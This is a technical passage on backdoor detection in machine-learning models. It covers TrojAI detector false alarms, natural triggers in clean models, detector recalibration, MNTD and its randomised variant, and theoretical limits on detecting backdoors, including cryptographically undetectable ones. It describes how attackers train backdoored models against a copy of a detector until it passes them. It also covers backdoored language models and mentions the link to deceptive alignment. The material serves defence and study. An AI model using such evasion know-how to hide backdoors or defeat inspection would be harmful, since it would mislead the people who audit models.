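Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took each competing team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged. Across the first twelve rounds, they found 126 such models out of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three.

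If detectors made independent mistakes, it would be fairly rare for several to be wrong about the same model. A second detector's opinion may therefore be worth less than it seems. Only a handful of teams competed, though, so "half" may have been just one or two detectors in some rounds.

To find what the misjudged models had in common, the researchers compared them with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. In round 4, they stood out only in the strength of their adversarial training, usually having trained on more strongly altered inputs than the others. In round 5, which was about text sentiment, half of the 36 misjudged models had trained on the same one of eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.

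The first finding is awkward because NIST had introduced adversarial training partly to make natural weaknesses easier to tell apart from planted ones. Perhaps it reduced those weaknesses but also made the clean models look unusual in some other way. The test can't show whether this happened. The patterns didn't appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble. The researchers also tested many settings separately, so a few would have stood out by chance.

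#### Searching clean models for triggers

A second experiment tested whether clean models have natural triggers as strong as planted ones. For each traffic-sign classifier from round 11, clean or backdoored, the researchers searched for a patch that would make it misclassify one kind of sign in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in a corner of the background, and repeated each search five times.

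A large background patch, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide image, reliably fooled clean and backdoored models alike, probably because the model treated it as the main sign. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of TrojAI's own triggers. These usually had a much lower success rate, but it was above 80% on some backdoored models.

Many of those strong patches were the planted backdoor. When the search started from a class the attacker had targeted, 73% of the strong patches sent the sign to the same wrong class as the real trigger, and most looked similar to it. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while TrojAI's own triggers worked almost every time.

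Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs did worse than patches from the search, although a small black square on the sign sometimes worked fairly well.

This suggests that measuring how reliably the suspected trigger works is a useful test for a flagged model. But round 11 was an odd choice for studying false alarms, since only 1 of its 108 clean models had fooled at least half of the teams. The experiment shows that clean models have weaker triggers than backdoored ones, at least for this kind of patch. It can't explain why detectors wrongly flagged so many clean models in other rounds.

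#### Weaknesses nobody searched for

Patches are only one kind of natural weakness. In a third experiment, researchers trained a classifier on more than a million satellite images and checked whether its error rate for each type of facility depended on irrelevant details, such as cloud cover or the time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors.

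That number somewhat overstates the certainty, because the researchers tried many time windows and reported the largest difference. Their method also assumes that details such as time and location are independent of each other, which seems unlikely for satellite images. They didn't run any backdoor detectors on the classifier, so the study doesn't show whether such weaknesses cause false alarms.

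There is even less evidence for language models. A clean model could learn from biased training data to give a toxic reply to some ordinary phrase, making that phrase a natural trigger. TrojAI's researchers set out to study this but have so far examined only planted backdoors. They compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two backdoored ones, one that gave condescending replies to the word "thick" and one that did so for "seriously". On five prompts for each word, the model with the matching backdoor put more attention on the word than the other two models did. It is unknown whether a natural trigger would attract the same attention.

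Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI overcame the problem of natural weaknesses with statistical tests and patch searches, but elsewhere in the report they list distinguishing these weaknesses from backdoors as future research. The experiments fit the second statement better.

### What to do with a flag

A flag from a learned detector is a reason to look more closely. These three steps can make it more informative.

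The defender can **recalibrate the detector on trusted benign models**, which should match the inspected model's architecture, parent and task, and have had about as much training. The defender runs the detector on these models and sets the cut-off at their highest score. If the inspected model is benign and of the same kind, its chance of scoring above all n of them is 1/(n + 1). A false-positive rate of 5% therefore takes 19 trusted models, and a rate of 0.1% takes 999. Recalibration corrects a shift that affects all the scores, and it doesn't require any backdoored models. The defender should still test some backdoored models, because a cut-off high enough to pass every benign model may also pass most backdoored ones.

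Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights and then using trigger inversion to look for a trigger in the suspicious ones, because a weight-based detector gives only a probability and no evidence of what the backdoor does. Screening first also saves time. Xu and colleagues measured 57 seconds per model for Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method. At that speed, checking all 10,000 models in the marketplace would take more than six days, while checking the 585 flagged ones would take about nine hours.

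The defender can then add the recovered pattern to fresh inputs and measure how often it forces the same wrong answer. They should run the same search on the trusted benign models for comparison. If the pattern from the inspected model works nearly every time and those from the benign models work half the time, that is good evidence of a backdoor. The comparison is less helpful if the attacker accepts a backdoor that works only some of the time, since its success rate may be no higher than that of a natural weakness.

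Labelled proxies can help here too. TopoTrigger, an inversion method from SRI, finds several candidate patterns for each image classifier. A second classifier, trained on benign and backdoored models, uses the patterns' shape, colour and effect to predict whether the model has a backdoor. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

Judging the patterns by eye is less reliable. In a 2024 competition, researchers at Carnegie Mellon used an image generator to make recovered triggers easier to recognise. Survey participants then chose from eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For a clownfish patch, 92% chose correctly, but only 17% did for a strawberry patch and 5% for a texture like elephant skin.

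Failing to find a trigger doesn't show that the model is clean. For example, Neural Cleanse misses backdoors that shift every class to the next, and Yan and colleagues showed that training a backdoor more gently or more intensely can hide it from the search. The buyer then has to decide what to do with a model that is suspicious but not confirmed to have a backdoor.

Whether to reject a flagged model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If using a backdoored model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly rejecting a good one, it makes sense to reject any model with more than about a 1% chance of being backdoored. A flag that is right 15% of the time is then more than enough reason to reject a model if another is available, but it is far too weak to justify accusing the supplier of sabotage.

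Later users need a record of which attacks, architectures and training recipes the detector was tested on, how reliably the test backdoors worked, and how many benign models were used to set the cut-off. An entry might read: "The detector flagged none of 200 trusted benign ResNet-18 classifiers. It caught 90% of backdoors with small patches and attack success above 95%. It was not tested on filters, or on triggers that affect only one class." The first sentence of the entry supports a false-positive rate below about 1.5%, and the last covers kinds of backdoor that could still be present.

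### What a pass means

In the marketplace example, 9,415 models pass at the 5% false-positive rate, and 10 of them are backdoored. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, which is useful, especially since the check takes milliseconds.

This estimate holds only for backdoors that the detector catches 90% of the time. Suppose all 100 attackers among the 10,000 models used a method that the detector can't detect, so that it flagged their models at the same 5% rate as benign ones. It would catch 5 and pass 95, along with 9,405 benign models. Of the models that passed, 1% would be backdoored, the same as before the check. The buyer would see the same scores and a similar number of flags whether or not the detector could catch the attack.

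This can happen even when the test results were perfect. One of TrojAI's perfect-scoring detectors, for instance, did little better than chance on less reliable backdoors. A pass means only that the detector found no sign of the kinds of backdoor it was tested on in similar models. The other precautions that Reese and colleagues recommend, such as checking where a model came from and monitoring it in use, are still needed.

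A model can be unsafe to use even when the detector correctly passes it. In round 11, a large enough patch reliably fooled traffic-sign classifiers that had no backdoors.

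## Attackers who expect the detector, and what theory rules out

Most attackers in the tests so far didn't try to evade a learned detector. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can train a backdoored model until the detector classifies it as clean. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNTD, their detector with ten tuned queries, by giving the attacker the queries and all the meta-classifier's parameters. The backdoored models evaded detection every time, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. So despite its high AUC on ordinary backdoors, MNTD doesn't protect against an attacker who has the finished detector.

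### Keeping part of the detector secret

The simplest countermeasure is to keep the finished detector private, and Xu and colleagues suggest this would work in practice. But its files could leak, so they also designed a version of the detector for attackers who know the whole system except for some random numbers the defender draws just before an inspection.

In plain MNTD, the defender trains the queries and the meta-classifier together. In the robust version, the defender sets the meta-classifier's weights at random, freezes them and tunes only the queries. For example, take a single query for which each model outputs two probabilities, p and q. If the random weights give the score 3p − 2q, the defender looks for a query that makes backdoored proxies output a high p, and if they give −p + 4q, one that makes them output a high q. Different random weights therefore lead to different queries,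 so a model that an attacker has trained to give harmless outputs on one set may still be detected with another.

For each inspection, the defender draws new random numbers and tunes the queries again. They can reuse the proxies, which take up nearly all of the training time. One draw can also be used for a batch of models, as long as no attacker learns the numbers. Since each draw produces a new detector with its own range of scores, the defender should set a new threshold for each draw.

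To test the robust version, Xu and colleagues had the attacker prepare against random numbers of their own, while the defender used different ones. These are the AUCs:

| Task and trigger | Plain MNTD, no evasion | Robust MNTD, no evasion | Robust MNTD, attacker tries to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pasted | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits, blended | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.82 |
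| CIFAR-10 photographs, pasted | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, blended | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands, pasted | above 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Spoken commands, blended | above 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity use, pasted | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use, blended | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The randomness lowered the average AUC only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.96. The evasive attackers lowered it further, to 0.89. Xu and colleagues write that trying to evade the detector sometimes made a model easier to detect, but this is true only in comparison with plain MNTD. On every task, the robust version did worse against evasive attackers than against attackers who didn't try to evade it.

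These results cover only one kind of attacker, designed by the people who built the detector. All the random versions learn from the same proxies, so they may depend on similar signs of a backdoor, and a more skilful attacker might get past most of them. Although this kind of test proved that plain MNTD is weak, passing it doesn't prove that a detector is strong.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to build backdoored models that are hard to detect. MNTD did no better than chance on the winning entries, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted models. But new detectors later reached an AUC of 1.00 on models made with one of the winning methods.

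### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

It would be better to have a detector that no attacker could evade, but there are mathematical limits to this. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe detection as a game:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, all N training examples come from a clean distribution, P₀. If it lands tails, each example instead has a probability γ of coming from the attacker's distribution, P_b.
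2. A standard training algorithm produces a model from these examples.
3. The detector receives the model's parameters and some fresh clean examples, and has to say how the coin landed.

Guessing gives an error of 1/2. A universal detector would have to keep its error below some α less than 1/2 for every allowed pair of distributions, without knowing which P_b the attacker chose.

Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If β is 0.001, the clean and poisoned data hardly overlap, which ought to make detection easy.

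They prove that universal detection is nevertheless impossible if there are infinitely many possible training examples and some overlap is allowed. For any detector, there is a clean distribution and an attack for which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is given the training data and the exact clean distribution, so a buyer who has only the model can't do better.

Real data has a finite number of possible examples, but the number is usually so large that this hardly helps. If there are K possible examples and K is large, the training set must contain at least about

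√(β × K × ln(1 ÷ 2α))

examples for universal detection to be possible. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so K is 256³⁰⁷². With β at 0.001 and an allowed error of 10%, the training set would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ photographs, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Of the eight datasets that Pichler and colleagues checked, only the smallest tables of data had realistic requirements.

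For a smaller example of the difficulty, suppose there are a million possible training examples, and clean data draws evenly from all of them. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 and draws only from those. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, where the maximum is 1. But a defender who looks at ten poisoned examples will probably see ten different items, each of which could just as easily have come from the clean data. Only repeats would look suspicious, and it takes 38 examples before a repeat is more likely than not.

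### What the defender gains by knowing the attack

A defender who knows which 1,000 items the attacker picked can detect poisoning from a single example by checking whether it is on the list. A poisoned example is always on the list, while a clean one is on it one time in a thousand, so the error is only 0.05%. If the attacker poisons just a tenth of the data, the defender needs more examples, but not many. Among 100 training examples, about ten will be on the list if the data is poisoned, and usually none if it is clean.

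In general, a defender who has the training data and knows both distributions can reach an error of

½ − ½ × D

where D is the total variation distance between the clean and the partly poisoned training sets, each taken as a whole. No detector can do better. If the attack barely changes the data, D is close to 0 and even this defender is nearly guessing.

Pichler and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which the attack comes from a restricted family and a defender can learn to recognise foreign data from clean examples alone. A detector that sees the training data and has enough clean examples can then do almost as well as one that knows the attack. Whether this is possible depends on which attacks are in the family.

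### Checking one input at a time

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if certain cryptographic problems are hard, a malicious trainer can backdoor some simple networks so that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given all the parameters and the training data. A buyer would have far less information than that.

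For this reason, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

In their game, the attacker first chooses an original function that outputs 0 or 1 from some class of functions. A trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class that differs from the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

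The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that almost always agree and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the "original", so the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 ÷ d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single number but can't answer 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension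 is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of this work, which Christiano and colleagues did there. A network with a million parameters could therefore be defended only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against because the defender can relearn the original function from the suspect function's outputs. Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on 200,000 random inputs and uses them to predict the output on the input being checked. The chance that the backdoor affected any of the 200,000 outputs is only about 18%, and a good enough learner will mispredict a new input at most 0.05% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh random inputs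 and takes a majority vote, which will almost always match the original function. If the suspect function's output differs from the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

This method can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. An even quicker defence works for decision trees that are not too large, if all inputs are equally likely. The defender only has to count the tests applied to an input before the tree gives its output. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will almost always be at the end of a long chain of tests, which ordinary inputs rarely reach.

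Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, have no efficient defence if certain cryptographic tools exist. An attacker can then change a circuit's output on a single input and scramble the circuit so that no efficient algorithm can detect the change.

### The proxies are the assumption

A defender who trains on proxies has some information about the attack but doesn't know its exact distribution. By drawing triggers from their formula, Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker's backdoor will resemble something the formula can produce. The detector couldn't learn anything without this assumption, although they describe MNTD as making none about the attack strategy. Pichler and colleagues argue that every successful detector must rely on some knowledge of the attacker, whether or not its designers state it.

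No detector trained on proxies can cover every attack. More proxies from the same formula make the detector better at recognising the attacks it already covers. Adding another kind of attack to the training set widens the detector's range, but some attacks will still fall outside it. Training only on benign proxies doesn't avoid the problem either, because the detector then has no information about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues proved that universal detection is impossible without such information.

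The VC result loosely supports Huster and colleagues' advice to avoid models much larger than the task requires. A smaller model usually belongs to a less flexible class, so defence is possible against a wider range of backdoors. But the result covers checking single inputs for randomly chosen triggers, and may not apply to inspecting whole models.

### How close real attackers come to the worst case

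These impossibility results are about the worst case, and practical attackers may be much less capable. Pichler and colleagues let the attacker's distribution be almost anything, including distributions useless to a real attacker. For example, someone who picks 1,000 ordinary examples out of a million changes the data but gains no control over the model. A real attacker needs a trigger they can use and a model that passes the buyer's accuracy check, which rules out many of the hardest cases. Detectors have also caught many attacks that were missing from their proxy models, when the attacker wasn't trying to evade detection. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific situations.

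Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out a further limit on attackers who can only poison training data, which is that they have to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the rule, a defender with 1,000 such examples can recover it by running the same training. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

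Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's attempt to reconstruct the rule both succeeded when the key was a single position in the text, but did no better than chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

This is of limited help to a buyer, who usually has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule of a known backdoor, not detecting whether a model has one. It also excludes attackers who set the parameters directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' malicious trainer does.

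*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes existing cryptographic backdoors that rely on scrambled circuits as far from practical. However, it extends undetectable backdoors to some deep networks with a restricted design.

But attackers don't need cryptography to defeat a published detector. Those who evaded plain MNTD every time used ordinary training and a copy of the detector. This is a more pressing problem for most defenders than the worst case, and secret random numbers at least partly address it.

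Some defences don't depend on detection. A buyer who pays someone else to train a model can supply the random numbers for the training, although they then need proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the true pattern of labels the model is supposed to learn. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering inputs while the model is in use, alongside their other precautions, because no single safeguard is enough.
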